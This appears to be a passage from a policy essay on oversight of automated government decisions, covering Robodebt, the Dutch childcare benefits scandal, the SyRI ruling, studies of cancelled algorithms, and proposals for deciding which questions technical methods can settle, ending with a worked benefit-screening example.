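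Relying on individual appeals has a serious weakness. A tribunal can correct every case it hears and still leave the policy unchanged, because the people who win stop complaining and most people never appeal. A court or regulator that reviews only the cases brought to it may not notice that thousands of others contain the same mistake.

Lawyers and consultants did not provide effective oversight either. The law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services unfavourable draft advice in August 2018, and the department paid for it but never had it finalised. Campbell decided that the consultants PwC should not deliver a critical report they had nearly finished. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the problem with her supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to Campbell about it a year later, but Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

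### What ended Robodebt, and what changed afterwards

Madeleine Masterton sued the government in the Federal Court in February 2019. Days later, the department recalculated her debt as part of an effort to avoid a ruling on averaging. The government tried the same with Deanna Amato, who sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaging was unlawful. On 19 November, five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

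The New Daily (2023) reports that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and that the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. A settlement of $1.2 billion followed in 2020. The commission estimated that the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million, a net loss of $565 million.

The commission made 57 recommendations. Besides a common legal framework for automated decisions, it wanted the government to consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit those decisions. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, that ministers receive legal advice on budget proposals along with the proposals, and that the tribunal publish decisions that settle important legal points. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, counts 56 recommendations and reports that the government accepted all of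 them, at least in principle, in November 2023.

Reform of the tribunal has gone furthest. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and the law requires it to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. The framework for automated decisions was still unfinished in late 2026, more than three years after the report. Few of the agencies in the information commissioner's review disclosed their use of automated decisions. Meanwhile, the government had made the aged-care tool compulsory without a trial. The Ombudsman's critical report on that tool is a better sign, because this time he questioned the department's understanding of the law.

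### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error in their childcare benefit claims. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The tax office used a discriminatory algorithm, and people often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal, but the largest demands for repayment had another cause.

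From 2013 the office used a model that learned from past applications to score new ones by risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A technical response could have addressed this fault by removing the input and testing whether other data still revealed nationality.

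A tax office rule, not the model, determined how much a family had to repay. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and the office held that anyone who could not prove they had paid their full share was entitled to nothing. Suppose care cost €10,000 and the benefit covered 90%. A mother should have paid €1,000 but could prove only €900. Under a proportionate rule, her recognised costs would be €9,900 and her benefit €8,910, so she would owe €90. Under the tax office's rule, she owed all €9,000.

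The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld this reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Politicians had also demanded tougher enforcement after a public scandal in 2013 over a gang that brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits. One anti-fraud team then stopped payments to hundreds of parents, without needing a risk score, because they used a childcare agency it suspected.

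Even with a perfectly fair and accurate model, the office would therefore have identified the mother with €100 missing and demanded €9,000 from her. With a proportionate rule and the same biased model, she would have faced an unfair investigation but a bill of only €90. Both faults needed correcting, but the disproportionate rule cost her far more, and only legislators, judges or the officials who chose that reading of the law could correct it.

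Dutch oversight was slow as well. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax office advised compensating the parents whose payments the anti-fraud team had stopped, and the National Ombudsman recommended the same that year. Managers disregarded the advice, and most parents waited years. One journalist at the newspaper Trouw and another at the broadcaster RTL kept investigating, as did members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, the tax office, parliament and the courts. By the time the government resigned the next month, it had promised victims at least €30,000 each.

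### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate Dutch system, authorised by law from 2014. Municipalities and national agencies could ask the social affairs ministry to combine their records on the people in an area, including data on work, taxes, debts, housing and benefits. A secret risk model flagged addresses or people to investigate for fraud. These projects concentrated on poorer neighbourhoods.

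Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology for it. But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance, because the government could combine large amounts of data while people could not check how the model worked or even learn that it had scored them. The government did not appeal.

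The judges struck down the law partly because the government would not disclose SyRI's model, a refusal that would have defeated a technical audit. Without the model, they could hardly have tested whether the system made false accusations or poor predictions, and they did not find that it had. A court has the advantage of being able to rule without such a finding, so the claimants did not have to wait for someone to be wrongly fined.

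The SyRI case is also evidence against the view that a vote in parliament is enough to make a system legitimate. The Dutch parliament had passed the necessary law in 2013 with hardly any debate, although the data protection authority had criticised it. The judgment also did not stop other profiling of benefit claimants. Rotterdam kept using its fraud model until 2021, and Amsterdam continued to develop Smart Check.

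### How systems come to be cancelled

These cases are famous because they went so badly, so they may make oversight look worse than it is. Two studies have collected larger numbers of cases.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Data Justice Lab, a British research group, identifies 61 cases in which agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled government systems. The cases came from experts' suggestions and searches of news reports and official documents. Agencies had already put 31 of the systems into use. Nine more ended after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums adopted in advance, mostly on facial recognition. The table gives the most common factors in the decisions, and a case can appear in several rows.

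| Factor | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials' or politicians' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

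Supporters of technical methods can point to the top row, since whether a system works is largely a question of measurement. In the best example, the German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent evaluation of a predictive policing system during its trial and used the results in deciding not to adopt the system. The 19 cases of legal action include nine in which city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing, so courts played a smaller part than one might assume from the total.

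Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against systems run by governments and companies. In 24 of them, the operator had abandoned the system by the time the paper was written. Most of those operators did so voluntarily, often after bad publicity. Oregon dropped a four-year-old project to predict child maltreatment two weeks after a critical Associated Press report. Abandonment through courts and regulators took much longer, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement.

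In a similar dispute, Arkansas introduced an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people would get through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The algorithm cut the hours of many people with chronic disabilities, and no official could explain the cuts to them. One of those affected asked the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. The state did so three years later, after a state court ruled the system invalid. It paid $460,000 to three people who had sued. Hundreds of others got no compensation, and interRAI, which developed the algorithm, paid nothing.

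Cancelling a system often leaves its past decisions in place. Johnson and colleagues found that most operators did not reopen the cases their systems had decided, and vendors could sell the same product elsewhere. When the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a tool that predicted where crime would occur, the company changed its name a month later and kept other police customers.

Neither sample shows how often oversight works. Campaigners succeeded in 60% of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, but the researchers picked those cases partly because plenty of public information existed about them. Suppose the public hears about 40 harmful systems in a country and campaigners stop 24 of them, which is also 60%. Oversight has then stopped 2.4% of the country's harmful systems if there were 1,000 in total, or 48% if there were 50. Nobody knows the total, because most governments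 don't publish complete lists of the systems they use.

The samples are also weak evidence about why systems are cancelled. Redden and colleagues looked only at cancelled systems, so they cannot tell whether surviving systems attracted as much press criticism. Cases that reporters had covered were easier to find, which makes reporters seem more influential than they were. A cancellation is not always a success, since an agency may abandon a useful system because of unfair press coverage. To measure oversight properly, researchers would need to draw a random sample from a complete register, judge independently which systems were harmful, and then see which ones the authorities had stopped.

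Accounts of individual cases also need checking. Johnson and colleagues write that a Dutch court stopped an algorithm that had falsely predicted benefit fraud by thousands of people. They seem to merge the SyRI case with the childcare benefits scandal. The judges in the SyRI case did not find that the system had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people.

### When a government turns the rules to its own ends

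In the failures so far, institutions were too slow or too trusting. Another danger is that they work as designed, but for a government that wants to abuse them.

Peterson (2026) models this danger mathematically in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. An earlier government sets legal safeguards, agencies then adopt AI along with a procedure for checking its decisions, and a new government inherits both. The new government is autocratic with probability *δ*. Some of its possible actions are clearly legal and some are clearly illegal, but many are open to dispute. The checking procedure either passes or flags each action.

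Honest overseers need the procedure to be consistent and keep good records, but a dishonest government can use that consistency to learn exactly what passes. Peterson's example is a government that wants a regulatory agency to harass its opponents. In an ordinary agency, it would have to win over many officials. If 20 officials each independently had a 10% chance of refusing or calling a journalist, the chance that all of them would quietly comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a language model checks the cases instead, loyal officials can reword their justifications until each one passes.

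Peterson calls one result a codification dilemma. Once the rules deter blatant abuse, making the procedure even more standardised and auditable can raise the risk, because the remaining abuse stays within the rules. Peterson doesn't want governments to give up audits or standard procedures, but he would also judge safeguards by how much they help a future insider. His model includes limits on repeated attempts to get an action approved.

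This result comes from a model, so it cannot show how likely such abuse is. Robodebt also casts some doubt on the comparison with human officials. Many people in two departments knew or suspected that averaging was unlawful, and several objected, but the scheme still ran for more than four years. A dishonest government faces more obstacles when judgement is spread across many people, but a hierarchy under pressure to save money can overcome them.

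*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six real systems, tracing each through ten stages from the original idea to its current state. Three are from Western democracies: a network of licence plate cameras in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, and Amsterdam's Smart Check. The others are Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used to identify suspected militants as targets; China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system used against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang; and Sfera, a Russian facial recognition system.

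Researchers had expected systems in democracies and autocracies to differ significantly, but found many of the same enabling features in both, in different combinations. Police gained access to data that agencies had collected for other purposes. Some systems recorded traits that identify minorities, and users ignored the rules meant to ensure human oversight. Systems under central control, especially in the military and security services, often had no formal oversight. When several organisations shared a system, each could leave responsibility to the others.

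Combining data for one purpose makes it easier to misuse later, whoever is in power at first. SyRI's linked records would have been as useful for finding a government's critics as for finding benefit fraud. But the comparison is more useful for identifying warning signs than for measuring danger, because the researchers chose only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control. They cannot say how common the same features are in harmless software. A list of shared features can also hide how Smart Check differs from the Chinese platform, since outsiders could examine Smart Check and the city shut it down.

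### Courts, the press and elections

Defenders of political oversight can point out that it produced nearly all the evidence of its failures. Holmes could compel ministers to testify, Dutch journalists could publish leaked documents, and judges in The Hague could strike down a law passed by parliament. Failures are best documented where institutions are free to investigate. No public inquiry has questioned the officials behind the Chinese platform, so a comparison based on known scandals would favor the worst governments.

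Of the three institutions, elections gave these victims the least reliable help. The Australian inquiry was a Labor election promise, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and Labor won in 2022. But the government responsible for Robodebt had won the previous election in May 2019, after more than two years of public criticism and while the scheme was still running. In the Netherlands, the prime minister who resigned over the childcare scandal led his party to first place two months later. Even if all 381,000 Australian victims had voted on Robodebt alone, they would have made up little more than 2% of the electorate.

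Courts can protect a minority that small, and in both countries they eventually did. But they can act only when someone brings a case, and the Dutch administrative judges spent years enforcing the rule that ruined families. The press was often faster, but reporters can act only on what they can find out. Carney's ruling of March 2017 contained the legal argument that later defeated Robodebt. If the tribunal had published the ruling, journalists and legal aid lawyers could have used it 32 months before the government conceded.

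## Which questions can be left to technical methods?

Australian officials found in 2014 that averaging people's income produced inaccurate debts, but this finding did not stop the use of averaging. Measurement can show that a method fails without establishing who must act on the result. Several researchers have tried to determine in advance which questions can be answered with technical methods and which need a decision by someone with authority. They disagree most about decisions on individual benefit claims.

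### When a technological fix works

In December 2008, science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and economist Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for predicting when a technological fix will succeed. *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, an ASU News article from Sarewitz's university, explains the rules by comparing vaccination with teaching children to read.

1. *The technology itself must contain most of what links the problem to its solution.* A vaccine works reliably even in a badly run health system. A better way of teaching reading helps a child only if teachers' training and the organisation of schools change too.
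2. *People must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria.* Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effectiveness is hard to dispute, so doctors, schools and insurers can coordinate their work. No method of teaching reading has won lasting agreement that it works best.
3. *Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.* Vaccine makers have been improving theirs for more than two centuries.

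If a problem fails these tests, Sarewitz and Nelson would still fund research on it, but they think governments should describe that research as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, point out that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory to draw on or a standard core to improve. Almudi and colleagues would still use the rules to screen proposals. Experts would score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a complete failure on any one rule would reduce the combined score to 0, as happens when scores are multiplied. Volta's battery would have failed that screen, so a low score is a better reason for modest expectations than for refusing to try.

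Cryptographic proofs that an agency applied the same policy to everyone do well on all three rules. The proof itself establishes the result, anyone can check it, and cryptographers have long had standard tools for the task. Predicting which benefit claims contain errors does much worse on these rules. Flagging a claim achieves nothing until an investigator acts on it, and Amsterdam's results looked fair or unfair depending on the measure used. Researchers who tried to predict life outcomes from detailed data mostly did little better than a simple formula.

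Technical methods could solve only part of the problem with the American health score. Changing the score's target made the ranking measurably fairer, but whether extra nursing helped anyone depended on the hospital.

The rules also only predict whether a fix will work. A system that identified every person at a demonstration might pass all three.

### Four roles for computing

Research can be useful where no fix is available. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes four roles research can play and a danger that comes with each.

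Computing can serve as a *diagnostic* by measuring a problem. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that several commercial face-analysis systems performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and campaigning led some governments to restrict facial recognition. The danger is that people may focus on meeting the measure itself, as some practitioners do when they strictly enforce the 80% ratio from American hiring rules and overlook other kinds of bias. Measuring a problem also does not solve it, since a government can know how many people are homeless and still not house them.

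As a *formalizer*, computing requires people to specify what they want. Suppose a city can give a grant to one of two families. The grant would lower the Ahmeds' risk of eviction from 80% to 70%, or the Bakers' from 40% to 10%. The city should help the Bakers if it wants to prevent as many evictions as possible, but the Ahmeds if it wants to help the family at greatest risk first. Abebe and colleagues cite research on subsidies in which two defensible goals like these sometimes lead to exactly opposite rankings of households.

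When designers formalize a problem, they may leave out whatever is hard to quantify and use the data they have. For example, some bail tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, which many people do because they have no transport or mistake the time. According to Abebe and colleagues, bail hearings legally concern the narrower and more serious risk that the defendant will flee or violently harm someone.

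Computing can serve as *rebuttal* by showing what software cannot do. One example is the proof that several fairness measures conflict. A group of computing experts also told US Immigration and Customs Enforcement that no method could reliably assess whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society", and the agency later dropped its plan. But critics who argue only that a system doesn't work may prompt someone to build one that does. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty made this point about surveillance cameras, suggesting that the worst outcome might be that they work perfectly.

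A discussion of software can stand in for a discussion of the wider policy it serves. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* describes software for welfare in Indiana, housing for homeless people in Los Angeles and child protection in Allegheny County, but her main concern is how America treats poor people. Many readers who would not open a book about poverty policy will read one about algorithms. However, this focus can make software a scapegoat, as partly happened in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

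### Designing the whole office

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that researchers have studied the wrong object. Like Selbst and colleagues, he thinks fairness depends on the whole system in which a model is used, not just on the model. He would ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", in which officials and software share the work.

Hiring software could pass a bias audit without predicting how well people do the job, for example by picking applicants at random. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate in a video interview, one tool gave the same interview a much higher score.

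Narayanan separates three levels of an office's work: its goals, the policies that serve them, and decisions on individual cases. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials mostly cannot settle their goals first, because people learn how much they value speed over accuracy, for example, only by comparing specific policies. Technologists tend to assume that the goals are already settled. Coyle and Weller expected machine learning to expose trade-offs that politicians had left implicit, but on Lindblom's account officials may not yet have decided how to make those trade-offs. Technologists can then end up making the choice without the authority to do so, and they may pick whatever is easiest to program. Narayanan suggests setting goals while building and testing the model, so that officials can see what each version would do.

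He also wants more measurement where offices rely on intuition. The New York bail study left open how risky a defendant must be before a judge should jail them. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson addressed this by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify jailing them. Others can dispute the survey, but it shows that evidence can inform the choice of a threshold.

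Narayanan leaves other questions to democratic politics. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an eligible neighbourhood. Researchers can measure that gap, but Narayanan thinks the public must decide how far a company has to make up for a history of segregation. He expects fierce resistance to any fairness formula the public rejects.

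### Two proposals from 2026

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts from the dilemma that governments need experts to handle complicated problems, but courts and voters cannot easily check what experts do. They check procedure instead, and the resulting paperwork makes decisions even harder to understand. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in an air quality standard, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation.

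Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar, thinks AI could make agencies more "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand a decision and see who is responsible for it. It could help most with routine decisions made in large numbers, such as benefit claims, by finding inconsistencies and telling each applicant which evidence was missing. For technical rules such as air quality standards, it could help courts and citizens question a long record. But some choices depend on values, such as how to weigh privacy against security. For these, Caputo would use AI only to set out the options and who would win or lose from each. Using AI to resolve such a choice would make a political judgement look neutral, and the choice would still need democratic approval, however capable the system was.

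Caputo proposes that each system have a file recording its purpose, data, tests, changes and the officials responsible. An update that substantially changed who gets a benefit would need a new public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Such deference is worth little if an agency can choose a lenient auditor, a risk that New York's hiring audits illustrate. Caputo warns that an agency that builds an AI guide to its own proposals could design it to stress their benefits and play down their drawbacks.

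Being routine is a weak reason for leaving a decision to technical methods. Robodebt was routine benefit work, but its fault lay in a rule that officials presented as a way of checking income. A mistake in a shared system affects every case it handles, although Caputo notes that a correction does too, whereas correcting one official changes little.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, draw the line by what is at stake. They propose a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that governments may not hand to software, however capable it becomes. A decision belongs to this core if it

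- determines fundamental rights,
- exercises coercive power,
- has irreversible consequences, or
- requires moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance.

Engin and colleagues argue that a legitimate decision of this kind needs a person who makes it, answers for it and can lose their position over it, whether or not software makes worse decisions. Having one AI system check another adds a step without making such a person responsible. Better software makes the problem harder, because officials have less reason to question it. Some harms appear only across many decisions, so Engin and colleagues also want institutions to monitor the overall pattern.

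Engin and colleagues accept the objection that software can be more consistent and easier to inspect than the office it replaces, but they reply that it improves the decisions without supplying anyone who answers for them. One could object that the officials who wrote the rules answer for the decisions. Engin and colleagues reply that nobody can write rules for circumstances they did not foresee. This argument works for moral judgement but less well for the rest of their list. A parking fine, for example, is coercive, but a rule can specify it completely.

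The two proposals conflict over benefit claims. Caputo considers them the most promising use of AI, while Engin and colleagues list a single welfare decision among their examples of the core, although they leave the core's exact boundary in welfare for later work. Dividing a claim into smaller tasks reduces the conflict, because software can add up payslips without deciding whether a family loses its income.

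### A worked case: screening benefit claims for errors

Suppose a city handles 10,000 claims for housing benefit a year and wants software to find those with errors.

Staff begin by checking 1,000 randomly chosen claims and find errors in 100, so the true rate is probably between 8% and 12%. The city paid too much in 55 of these cases and too little in 45, and 40 of the errors came from one confusing question about irregular wages. Staff can establish all this by measurement, and can run a trial to see whether a clearer form prevents errors like those 40. The elected council has to vote on whether the remaining errors justify scoring every claimant, because measurement can't settle that. It could reasonably stop after changing the form. Suppose the new form works, and the council still wants to screen for the other 600 or so errors a year.

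The count already depends on what staff treated as an error. They can report how many claims are wrong by more than €1, €10 or €50 a month, but those counts don't show which threshold should matter. Someone also has to decide whether a missing document is an error, and whether the city's own mistakes count. These definitions determine who may face an investigation, so the council should set them, within national law.

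Choosing the target means deciding what the model should predict. Old investigations are a convenient source of training data, but they cover only people officials already suspected, a problem that random checks avoid. The city can also have two officials check the same 200 files separately. If they nearly always agree about wages but often disagree about whether a couple live together, a model trained on their findings about couples will reproduce the officials' opinions. The city cannot use measurement to decide whether to predict overpayments, which helps it recover money, or underpayments, which helps claimants. Following Lindblom, the developers could build both versions and, before the council votes, show it which claims each would flag.

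The threshold requires a comparison of costs. Let *b* be the average value of correcting an error, *k* the staff cost of a check and *h* the burden on the claimant. A check is worthwhile if the probability of an error, *p*, satisfies

*p* > (*k* + *h*)/*b*

Suppose *b* is €600 and *k* is €60. If the city ignores the burden on claimants, it should check every claim with a probability above 10%. If it values that burden at €120, the threshold rises to 30%.

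| Threshold | Claims checked | Errors found | Correct claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500 | 380 | 1,120 |
| 30% | 500 | 220 | 280 |

The lower threshold finds 160 more errors but puts 840 more people with correct claims through a check. Analysts can estimate every number in the table. They can also survey people about how bad a check is, as Stevenson and Mayson did for jail, though non-claimants may misjudge what claimants want. The council still has to choose *h* and decide whether money recovered from a poor household counts as a full gain, since the household loses what the city gets back.

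To test the model, the city can run it for six months without showing anyone the scores, then check a random sample of claims, including unflagged ones, to learn how many errors the model misses. The test should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as checking everyone with irregular wages, and report errors separately for groups large enough to measure. The council should decide beforehand which gaps between groups it will tolerate and how much better than the simple rule the model must be, because officials who have already spent the money will be tempted to call any result a pass.

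When the model flags a claim, software can show the claimant which payslip conflicts with which entry. By Engin and colleagues' reasoning, an official should make any decision to cut the benefit, and should have the time and power to disagree with the model. The city can test these officials by planting errors, and should recheck some cases that nobody appealed. Lawmakers or the council must decide who has to prove what, whether payments continue during an appeal, and whether a successful appeal also corrects other people's claims.

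The cost of appeals and explanations, which Narayanan says researchers rarely measure, can also change which model is best. Suppose a more complicated model finds 20 more errors among the 500 flagged claims, worth €12,000 in total, but explaining each flag takes staff half an hour longer. At €60 an hour, the extra time costs €15,000, so the simpler model is better.

Finally, the city needs a way to withdraw the system. Monitoring can show that accuracy has fallen or that an update has changed who gets flagged. Someone must have the power to switch the model off when that happens, and someone must decide whether to reopen past cases. The council could make its permission expire after two years, so that use of the system ends unless the council votes to renew it.

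### Who draws the line

Anyone who sorts questions into technical and political ones gains power over the answers. The council may never vote on the 30% threshold if the vendor calls it a calibration setting, and councillors can ignore an unwelcome test result by calling it political. Deciding which questions are technical is therefore a political choice that no expert can make neutrally.

This is true, but a disputed line can still be useful. American courts have argued over a similar one for more than a century. According to Caputo, judges in the railway era began to keep questions of law for themselves and leave technical analysis to regulators. Later they deferred to agencies on the law as well, until the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024. Each change moved power between courts and agencies, which fits the objection. But because the line existed, lawyers could see it move and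 argue about where it belonged. In Austria, by contrast, the vendor and the employment service gave different accounts of how the thresholds were set, which made it hard to hold anyone to a stated reason for them.

The city could adopt a rule that doubtful cases go to the council, because councillors can return a question to the engineers but cannot reverse a choice they never knew about. This would take time, and councillors given fifty settings might approve them all without reading them. The list of questions sent to the council therefore has to be short, and someone still has to decide which ones to leave off.
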